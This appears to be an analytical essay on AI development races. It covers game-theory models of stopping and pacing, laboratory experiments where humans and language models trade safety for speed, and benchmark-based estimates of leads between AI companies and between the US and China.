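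Faster detection moves the boundaries between the zones in opposite directions. If two firms plan to stop on the same day, each is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If confirmation takes years, waiting means years of unnecessary risk, so a firm that trusts the other enough stops without waiting. If it takes months, waiting adds little risk, so both firms prefer to wait and neither stops. Faster detection therefore undermines simultaneous stopping, but it helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival will follow sooner.

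Suppose the numbers are the same as before and each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If detection takes more than about 28 months on average, the firms can still stop together. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. On this reasoning, an effort that makes AI companies only somewhat more transparent could be worse than no effort at all.

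By the paper's formulas, faster detection has this harmful effect in the example only if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, stopping first becomes worthwhile before simultaneous stopping breaks down. Below about 5%, no speed of detection is enough. These percentages are low because stopping is worth much more than racing in the example, and they would change with the level of danger.

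Very fast detection doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. At 8% trust, even with almost instant detection, the paper shows only that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most about 30%. Tripling the odds that a rival is rational cuts this upper bound to a ninth.

The analysis also assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again. If firms could restart, the ceiling would no longer hold. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that threats to resume could then support either an earlier stop or a longer race.

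### Letting a follower catch up

Firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can slow down and speed up again. The safety threshold, the highest capability that safety research has made safe, rises at a constant speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of one. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above the threshold, the hazard may increase with the gap between them, and it continues even if both firms pause, until safety research closes the gap.

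Under *racing*, both firms always develop at full speed. Under *pacing*, when both firms are at the threshold, they advance with it at speed *g*. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether and when to wait for it. A firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at a rate β.

Which of these patterns is an equilibrium depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant level of risk that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it really is. Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges:

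- below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not;
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

Each cutoff is the hazard at which the risk of racing equals the extra profit growth it brings. Racing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by only (1 − g)(α − β), because each is hurt by the other's progress. If the hazard is greater than this, both would be better off pacing. But a firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, since its rival keeps racing. When the hazard is between these two values, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each does better by racing if the other races.

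In this model, a leader may deliberately give up its lead. In one of the paper's examples, the leader is on the safety threshold, the follower is 0.1 units of capability behind, and the threshold rises at half of full speed. If the leader slows to that speed, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time.

Measured against the leader's current rate of profit, racing from the start is worth 0.345 to the leader. Waiting is worth 0.370 if the follower catches up and then slows down too, but only 0.340 if the follower keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again. The leader should therefore let the follower catch up only if it expects the follower to slow down once they are level. When safety research is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting for it, so it races forever.

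For Dafoe's question about sustaining a known lead, this means that a leader can lose its lead even when it knows how large the lead is and could keep it. Someone who later saw only that the follower had caught up could easily conclude that the leader had been unable to stay ahead, when it had chosen to hold back.

### How long a release lag pacing can survive

In the last part of the paper, each firm sees its rival's internal progress only after a fixed release lag *L*, which is also when new capabilities start to earn profits and create risk. The firms start level, and both are pacing. Each keeps pacing as long as everything it has seen of its rival is consistent with pacing. If not, it races from then on.

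A firm that breaks the arrangement by secretly switching to full speed gains 1 − g units of capability on its rival per unit of time, so it is L(1 − g) ahead when the first evidence appears. Since both firms have the same top speed, the rival can never close the gap. If safety research moves at half of full speed and the release lag is six months, the lead is three months.

In the middle range of risk, cheating becomes more attractive as the lag grows. The longest lag at which mutual pacing survives, L*, is the one at which a firm gains equally from cheating and from continuing to pace:

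B(L*) = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

The right-hand side is the value of pacing forever, with *r* as the discount rate. B(L) is the value of racing against a rival that paces for a time *L* and then races. The result also requires that the hazard never rises to (1 − g)α, however far the frontier runs ahead. Below the middle range, mutual pacing fails at any lag. Above that range, it can hold at any lag, because getting ahead is not worth the risk even if the rival never finds out.

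The limit, L*, is very sensitive to the level of danger. Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a constant hazard whenever the frontier is above the threshold. The middle range of hazards then runs from 0.5 to 1. At a hazard of 0.5, L* is zero, so pacing fails with any lag. L* is about 0.20 units of time at a hazard of 0.7 and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9, and there is no limit at 1. These numbers cannot be converted into months, because the parameters are illustrative. But they show that two companies with the same release lag and slightly different views of the risk could reach opposite conclusions about whether a pacing agreement would hold.

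Revealing internal progress before release shortens the lag and can make an agreement possible. Fudenberg and Koh give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as an example of an outside evaluator that could work inside companies and track their research. Amodei's proposal that companies give evaluators employee-like access would serve this purpose if rivals learned enough of what the evaluators found. Transparency does not guarantee pacing, however, because racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. Companies that can see each other's progress clearly may still race because each expects the other to.

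### Why the papers disagree about transparency

*Racing to the Precipice* and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* reach nearly opposite conclusions about openness, partly because they examine openness about different facts. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable each team is, so a leader knows how close its rival is and how much safety it has to give up to stay in front. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped, and so knows that it can stop as well. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms see each other's capabilities, but they use this information mainly to check whether the rival is still pacing.

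Checking is useful only if firms can react to what they find. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once, so rivals can't respond to a careless team or learn to trust a careful one. When firms choose repeatedly, the prospect of a response can discourage cheating. If there is a single prize for the first to finish, a small lead is crucial. If profits instead continue for as long as there is no disaster, both firms have something to protect, and coming second is less of a loss.

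AI companies can change their plans within months, which favours the models in which rivals can react. But close to a capability that would decide the race, they might have no time to respond, and the one-off model would fit better. Whether a disclosure helps or does harm could therefore depend on when in the race it is made.

It may also be possible to separate the helpful information from the harmful kind. An evaluator could confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without publishing exactly how far ahead or behind it was. None of these papers models such an arrangement, and it might be hard, because evidence of a company's pace is also some evidence of its position.

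### Knowledge as an assumption

All of these papers assume how much each team knows and derive behaviour from it, so they do not show how much a real team can know. *Racing to the Precipice* compares teams that know their rivals' capabilities exactly with teams that know only the range of possible capabilities. A real AI company's knowledge is somewhere in between, because it has benchmark results for a rival's released models but has to guess about the rest. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms know that the release lag is exactly *L*. In practice, a rival's lag is private information and could change from one model to the next.

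The signals in the models are also more reliable than real ones. In *Racing to Ruin*, news that a rival has stopped is always true. A real company could announce a pause, shut down a well-known training run and continue in a data centre that its rivals did not know about. Faster news would then be less useful, and the relevant delay would be the time needed to verify a stop, which could be much longer than the time needed to hear about it.

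## Laboratory experiments with simulated races

Race models assume that teams work out their best strategy and expect their rivals to do the same. In most experiments that test this assumption, players can see their rival's progress, so the results are mainly evidence about what happens to a known lead.

### Whether leaders work harder

Harris and Vickers's 1987 model predicts that leaders work harder than followers. Zizzo tested the model in *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (2002) and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps when the followers were far behind. As the gap widened, the race also did not come close to a monopoly in which only the leader was still trying.

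Breitmoser and colleagues had players compete for an open-ended series of prizes. Small changes to the rules affected the players' strategies much less than the theory predicted, and in most versions one player settled into a lasting lead. Investment was highest when rivals were close. *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2006), an earlier version of the study, attributes this mostly to imperfect decisions rather than a special wish to beat a close rival. The explanation assumes that players usually pick the better option but make mistakes, more often when a mistake lowers their payoff only slightly.

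A player who has earned a lead may be more willing to invest than other people. The 2025 experiment *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reduces this problem because the experimenters decided who started ahead. Players who were level tried hardest, leaders tried less hard, and followers tried least. Starting ahead raised a player's chance of winning. Players invested more after a round in which knowledge had spilled over between them.

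In these experiments the leader has the advantage, at least when new work builds on old work and everyone can see the gap. But judging by the followers in Zizzo's experiment, a moderate lead may not discourage rivals.

### Adding a choice about safety

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) let players trade safety for speed. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the choices of 338. Each player ran a company that raced against one rival. In every round, each chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

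If both players chose Safe in a round, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After every round, players saw their rival's choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position.

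Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright with a 10% risk of losing everything, and can expect about 99 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect fewer than 7 points. In the group with a maximum risk of 10%, however, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each, slightly more than if both had always chosen Safe.

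Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk (the difference was about 0.03 standard deviations). In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation higher. Players' choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced.

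### How much falling behind matters

The finding in the paper's title is exploratory, because the researchers looked for it after their registered predictions had failed. It is also weaker than the title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 57% of the time. The estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant in an analysis that excludes players' first-round choices.

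The estimates show the opposite pattern after players had themselves chosen Unsafe, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. When the analysis assumes that position has the same effect throughout the race, followers choose Unsafe slightly less often than leaders, if anything.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of whether a player would choose Unsafe. The same analysis implies that a player who would choose Unsafe half the time after a round in which both had played safe would choose it about 65% of the time if the rival had chosen Unsafe instead. But some pairs are more aggressive than others throughout, and a registered analysis that allows for this lowers the estimate to about 57%, with the effect just short of statistical significance.

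The rules also make it hard to tell why a player who is behind chooses Unsafe. An Unsafe move gains half a step on a Safe one, so a player can be one step behind only if the rival has chosen Unsafe two more times. The player may be afraid of falling behind, retaliating for the rival's Unsafe moves, or trying to earn more. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, so one who is sure to lose can choose Unsafe at no risk and earn more in every round.

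### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had AI language models play the same race against copies of themselves (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026). They compared seven models with 340 of the human players over the first five rounds. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. Three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Only GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average.

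People also differed from one another much more than runs of the same model did. A computer analysis sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, and the human players showed all eleven. Claude Opus 5's races fell into only two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

The models also responded to different information than people did. For people, the rival's last move was the most useful of five facts for predicting the next choice. It had 48% of the predictive weight, while the gap between the players had 14%. For GPT-5-nano, the gap had 44% and the rival's last move had 4%. Claude Opus 5 responded mostly to the level of risk, choosing Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

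In races with three to five players, falling behind seemed to make GPT-5-nano choose Unsafe more often. It chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. When the researchers told it to act as an executive who liked risk, the order reversed, with 63% for leaders and 50% for players in last place. Pham and colleagues think this probably happened because players that often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead, a problem that also affects the human data.

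It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. More capable models may do much better, but the study does not support using language models in place of people in race experiments.

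### Hiding a rival's score

Two studies varied what players knew about their rivals, so they bear more directly on the first half of Dafoe's question. In both, players paid for random numbers, called draws, and the highest number won. A good draw does not improve the next one, so these contests leave out the way AI research builds on earlier work.

Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, had 96 students compete in pairs for $10. In each of ten periods, a student could pay $1 for a draw. Every student played eight contests seeing only their own score and eight with a leaderboard that also showed the highest score so far. With the leaderboard, a follower knew the exact gap, while a leader knew only that they were ahead.

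The leaderboard reduced the average number of draws per contest from 8.50 to 7.54. Leaders drew less often once they knew they were leading. In the sixth period, leaders with a score of 15 or less paid for another draw 42% of the time without a leaderboard and 21% of the time with one. Followers who saw a top score in that range paid for another draw 48% of the time. Winning scores were also lower on average with a leaderboard. When another 172 students played in groups of four for $30, the leaderboard reduced the average from 18.83 draws to 14.93.

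Bossard, Möller and Roux (2026), in *Procuring New Ideas*, tested the effect of knowing one's rank separately from that of knowing the rival's exact score. They split 324 students into three equal groups, and each student played 60 short contests in pairs. A first draw of a number from 1 to 10 cost almost nothing, and a second cost 10 points. Before deciding whether to pay for the second draw, one group learned nothing about the rival's number, another learned who was ahead, and the third saw the rival's number. The prize was 20, 40 or 100 points, with 100 points worth €1.

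Learning their rank made no clear difference overall to how often players drew again, but leaders drew again less often and followers more often. Some players followed a consistent cut-off, drawing again only if their first number was at or below it. Among these players, the average cut-off for the smallest prize was about 3.3 without any information and 1.8 for leaders who knew their rank. For the largest prize, it was 6.7 without information and 7.6 for players who knew they were behind.

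According to the theory, seeing the rival's exact number should not change a leader's behaviour, because a leader who is unsure whether to draw again already expects the follower, who has more to gain, to do so. In practice, leaders competing for 40 points had an average cut-off of 5.6 when they saw the rival's number and 4.0 when they knew only their rank. Leaders and followers both drew again more often when their numbers were close. With the leader's number held constant, each extra point of difference between the two numbers reduced the odds of another draw by about 8% for leaders and 11% for followers.

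A close score was no reason to try harder in this game, because a follower with a 3 needs the same luck to beat an 8 as a follower with a 7. Bossard and colleagues had not predicted the effect, but it matches the higher investment in close patent races. If AI companies react in the same way, an evaluator could intensify a close race more by publishing exact scores than by publishing only a ranking.

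The two studies seem to conflict on whether information encourages effort. Showing exact scores instead of rank alone raised the chance of a second draw by 7 percentage points for the smallest prize but made no clear difference for the larger ones. Bossard and colleagues tested a theory in which information about rivals discourages effort when the prize is large compared with the cost of trying and encourages it when the prize is small. The prize in Hudja's contests was large in this sense, at ten times the cost of a draw. Hudja's leaders also could not see a follower close behind them, which may be another reason they relaxed.

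Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that public leaderboards encourage competitors. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied online contests to build the best prediction model. According to Bossard and colleagues, Lemus and Marshall estimated that Kaggle, which hosts such contests, would receive 21% fewer entries without its public leaderboards.

Information about rivals can also discourage players when nobody knows whether success is possible. Hudja and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Deck and Kimbrough in which players who saw that rivals had not succeeded had reason to doubt that anyone could. Hiding rivals' results led to better innovation outcomes. An AI company that learned of a rival's failed training run might likewise conclude that the method could not work, instead of relaxing because its lead was safe.

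### What players did not have to work out

Even when the experimenters hid the rival's score, estimating it was fairly easy. In Bossard's contests, a player who drew a 7 could work out that a rival who had also drawn had a 60% chance of a lower number, a 10% chance of the same number and a 30% chance of a higher one. An AI company does not know the range of results its rival could have reached or how often the rival has tried. Both studies recorded players' actions but not their estimates of the chance that they were ahead, so the results cannot show whether leaders are overconfident. To test that, experimenters would have to hide the rival's score, leave players to learn how fast rivals usually progress, and ask them during the race how likely it was that they were still ahead.

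No player in these races could use a lead to speed up later progress in the way research feedback might allow. The AI race also left out shared danger, because a setback harmed only the player who suffered it.

The stakes were small too. In the AI race, choosing Unsafe in a round earned about 3p more than choosing Safe, apart from its effect on the £2 prize. Larger stakes might make people more careful, or more determined to win. Players also had only two minutes per choice, while companies and governments make such decisions through boards, investors and officials, who have months to argue.

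## Measured gaps between released AI models

Players in most race experiments could see exactly how far ahead they were. AI companies come closest to knowing this when a rival releases a model, because they can then run the same tests on it as on their own models.

### From test scores to months

To measure a lead in months, researchers choose a score on a *benchmark* (a standard set of questions or tasks) and count the time between the dates when each side first released a model that reached it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. On several benchmarks, the first downloadable model to match it was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, so OpenAI's lead at those scores was 4.3 months. Researchers repeat this for many scores and benchmarks so that one lucky result matters less.

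Subtracting scores would be less reliable. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small increase in a benchmark score can be a large increase in capability, or the reverse.

According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a benchmark usually saturates after one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. A rival could beat the FrontierMath score by at most two percentage points, however much better its model was.

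*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a tradeoff in designing a longer-lasting test. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is precise, but only for models near that level. Varying the difficulty widely lets the test cover more models but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisy.

### How the Epoch index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The index can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as scores from other models link the tests each one took.

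Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method estimates models and benchmarks together. A model counts as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. An S-shaped curve connects the two:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability.

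On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and *a* = 0.15, models with capabilities of 140, 150, 160 and 170 would score about 50%, 82%, 95% and 99%. The same ten-point difference in capability changes the score by about 32 percentage points at the bottom of this range and about 4 at the top.

The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In its data, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. That is a little under one point a month, so a point equals roughly a month of progress at the frontier.

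Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, with lower and upper limits of 151.5 and 159.4. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released three weeks later, scored 152.0, with limits of 148.8 and 157.2. The difference equals about two months of progress, but each score is uncertain by about four months in either direction. If the two errors were independent and roughly bell-shaped, the chance that Gemini 3 Pro was ahead would be between 70% and 75%, depending on whether the limits are 90% or 95% limits. The true chance may be somewhat higher, because misjudging the difficulty of a benchmark that both models took would move both scores in the same direction.

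The error bars also don't account for how uneven real systems' abilities are across tasks. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* accounts for this by rating each model on four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for AI.

### Days and weeks between the top companies

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself under standard conditions, is the most up-to-date source for comparing companies in late 2026. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

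In early September 2026, Google's best model ranked tenth on this index. Google had expected to release its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June but still had not done so, and Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that many industry insiders doubted whether the company could catch up. Eight weeks later, Google ranked first with Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave the model 59 points, one more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had ranked first since 22 September.

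Claude Fable 5.2 soon overtook Carbon with a score of 65. Anthropic released it on 9 November (Voss, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*). On 17 November, Artificial Analysis placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place with 61 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*).

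| Model | Company | Date (2026) | Rank on entry | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | 1 | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google DeepMind | 28 October | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 1 | at least 9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 18 November | 3 | 0 |

The nine days counted for Fable 5.2 end with the 18 November ranking. If it still held first place on 5 December, it had led for 26 days by then. Carbon's 12 days are also open to dispute, because Google had offered the model only to selected users. Among models that anyone could use, Opus 5.5 led for 48 days.

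These dates also show the lead at particular scores. Anthropic reached 58 points 36 days before Google, Google reached 59 points 12 days before Anthropic, and Anthropic reached 61 points 9 days before Google. The lead passed from one company to the other twice within two months.

A larger lead in points was no safer. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 66, five points ahead of the best models from OpenAI and xAI. Eight days later, OpenAI had drawn level, according to *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

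A company can stay ahead much longer than any one of its models does, but only if it releases the next model in time. On 9 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first, nearly five points ahead of any other company's model. From then until 18 November, Anthropic seems to have held or shared first place except for the 12 days when Google led. It needed five models to do so, and none of them led for as long as two months.

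### Months between the United States and China

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the Epoch index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI, whose published data run to December 2025.

In the underlying data, such a figure depends heavily on the choice of dates. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 released on 25 July 2025 scored 145.3. The first American model to reach that level was OpenAI's o3, which was released on 16 April 2025 and scored 146.8. Measured by release dates, the American lead at that level was 3.3 months. But OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024. If the model it had then was as good as the one it later released, the lead was 7.1 months. Epoch's minimum of four months suggests that Epoch used the earlier date or an earlier estimate of the scores.

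A third way to measure the gap is to look back from a fixed date. Three more Chinese models, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, came out between September and December 2025, and none scored above 145.3. OpenAI had passed that level eight and a half months before the end of the year. A gap measured this way grows by a month each month until a better Chinese model appears, then drops suddenly.

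The upper end of Qwen3's error bar was 148.4. If that had been its true score, it would have been ahead of xAI's Grok 4, which came out 16 days earlier and scored 147.4. Averaging over many models reduces this kind of error, so the seven-month average is more reliable than any single comparison.

Policy writers tend to quote only the average. In *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, McGuire, Duffy and colleagues credit American export controls with helping to establish "a seven-month lead over Chinese competitors". Release dates can show that a lead exists but not what caused it. An average since 2023 also describes the present poorly if the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

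The Artificial Analysis index showed a narrow gap between the leading American and Chinese models in July 2026 and a wide one that autumn. On 24 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 61 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, a score of 57. Kimi K3 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released by early June. On 27 October, using a new set of tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the leading American model 58 and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 65, 19 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. To express these later gaps in months, someone would have to run older American models on the new tests and find out when the first model to score 46 was released.

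### Open and closed models

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download an open model's weights and run it, while a closed model is available only through services its developer controls. A study from May 2026 measured the gap between open and closed models with 17 benchmarks, 8 private and 9 public. Anyone can see the questions in a public benchmark, including people who train models.

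For most benchmarks, the researchers set a threshold at every 5% of the score. They measured the gap as the time from when the first closed model passed a threshold to when the first open model did. They rejected a threshold if a model missing from the benchmark's results would probably have changed the gap a lot. This left about 110 measurements.

The best open models were 8 to 10 months behind closed models on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Both gaps were smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and have grown since. The researchers dated each gap to the day an open model caught up. Using the closed model's release date instead would have made recent gaps look too small, because it would have left out thresholds that no open model had yet reached.

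The results were almost the same when the study included only Chinese open models, at least back to July 2024. They therefore also estimate the gap between China and the closed, mostly American, frontier, and they fit Epoch's average of seven months. But the two estimates are not independent, because almost all the study's data came from Epoch's collection of benchmark results. The study also left out closed Chinese models, and including them might have reduced the gap.

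The difference between results on private and public benchmarks suggests that developers of open models train towards public tests more than their closed rivals do. Their training data may have included some test questions, or they may have adjusted their methods until public scores rose. A model could then pass a public threshold but do worse on similar tasks it had not seen. The researchers suspected that the gap between open and closed models was even larger on real work, because closed companies have more varied data and more customer feedback, though they called this speculation.

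The estimate of 8 to 10 months may also be too long. Some testers ran open models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and technical faults at those companies can lower a model's score. OpenAI had access to parts of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this may have raised its models' scores. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky result. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to be lucky early.

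In the October revision of the Artificial Analysis index, private test sets or hidden answers made up 60% of the index, and the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model rose from 3 points to 12. The increase seems to support the idea that public tests overstate open models' ability, but privacy explains only part of it, because the gap was widest on two public tests. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very difficult expert questions, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Kimi beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public, so the kind of task clearly matters as well.

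The size of the gap also depends on what counts as open. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights when Artificial Analysis ranked it the best open-weight model. Among models that people could download, the best scored 32, 26 points behind the leader.

### Why published gaps disagree

Near the top of a saturated test, almost any lead produces only a small gap in scores, so a few percentage points can correspond to many months. In the earlier example, models with capabilities of 160 and 170 score 95% and 99%. If capability rises by one index point a month, that gap of four percentage points is a ten-month lead.

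Test makers replace saturated tests, but this makes old and new scores hard to compare. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Later that year, Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June, 60 in July and 62 in September. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* records the date of every set of scores it copies because both the tests and the models' results may be revised.

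Revising the tests can also change who is ahead. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points each and described Google as one of the top three companies again. Four weeks later, on the new tests, Astra led by seven points.

Spending has an even larger effect. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much computing they use on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much. That 23-point difference is larger than the gap between the United States and China on the same index. Fable 5.2, which ranked first, cost $26.54 a task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That was about four times as much as Neon, which scored four points lower. The models might rank differently at equal cost.

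Safety measures also make the models harder to compare. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request from an outside tester, the model refused to answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the tester could count this as a failure or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 try. Artificial Analysis used the older model on roughly 8% of tasks. Neither choice measures what Fable 5 could have done without the safeguards, which is what a rival most wants to know.

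Finally, sources may measure the gap from different leading models. In June 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the American lead as "real but shrinking", partly because the Artificial Analysis index put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 alongside GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 was then about five points behind Fable 5. Axios had a reason to leave out Fable 5, since Anthropic had shut off access to it after the US government put it under export controls. Whether the lead was shrinking therefore depended on whether the comparison included unavailable models.

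### What a leader can infer from public scores

A rival's released model is good evidence of the least the rival can do. If the model's score was honestly earned, the rival had that capability by the release date. The rival may have had it much earlier, or may have something better in private.

The leader's lead is therefore at most the difference in release dates plus the leader's own release lag. Suppose Anthropic had Fable 5.2 working six weeks before releasing it. Its lead over Google at 61 points was at most six weeks plus nine days, or 51 days. If Google had Neon working more than 51 days before releasing it, Google reached 61 points first. In November there was no such limit at 65 points, because Google had not yet released a model that scored that high.

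Even a company that is well ahead on every public test cannot rule out that a rival has already caught up with a model it hasn't released.

Among the top American companies, gaps of one or two points are too small to show which is ahead, and even a five-point lead can disappear in eight days. The leading company should expect to lose first place within weeks unless it has another model nearly ready.

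The evidence that American models lead Chinese ones is firmer. The best released American models score higher than their Chinese rivals on the Epoch index, the private benchmarks and the new Artificial Analysis tests, and most of the estimated gaps in months are larger than error in a single score could produce. The American government can be fairly confident that the country's released models are several months ahead, but it cannot tell from these scores whether the lead is four months or ten.

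## What can be inferred about unreleased models

A leader that wants to turn a gap in release dates into its true lead has to correct for both companies' release lags:

true lead = gap in release dates + own release lag − rival's release lag.

The leader knows every term except the last. The first two add up to the time between the leader reaching some level internally and a rival releasing a model at that level.

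Suppose an AI company reached a capability level 5 months before a rival released a model that matched it. If the rival is equally likely to have had that model for 1, 3 or 6 months before releasing it, the company's true lead is 4, 2 or −1 months, an average of 1.7 months. There is a one in three chance that the rival reached that level first.

A leader that ignored its rival's lag would estimate its lead at 5 months. The spread of possible lags matters as much as their average. If the rival always waited exactly 3⅓ months, the average lead would still be 1.7 months, but the leader would be sure it had been first. If short lags were more common, with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% for the same three values, the average lead would be 2.7 months and the chance that the leader had been second would be only 10%.

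Even the corrected figure describes the past, and both companies have kept working since.

### How long companies have held models back

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in 2023, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The guide suggests that companies have since shortened this period, citing GPT-5, which outside testers had for three weeks before its release in 2025. But three weeks is only a minimum, according to a footnote, because OpenAI's staff may have had the model for much longer.

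Many published figures are minimums of this kind. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long outside evaluators had access to models before release. miclchen used Claude for the research and spot-checked the results. The list leaves out many models because nobody disclosed how long their tests lasted, so it may not represent the industry.

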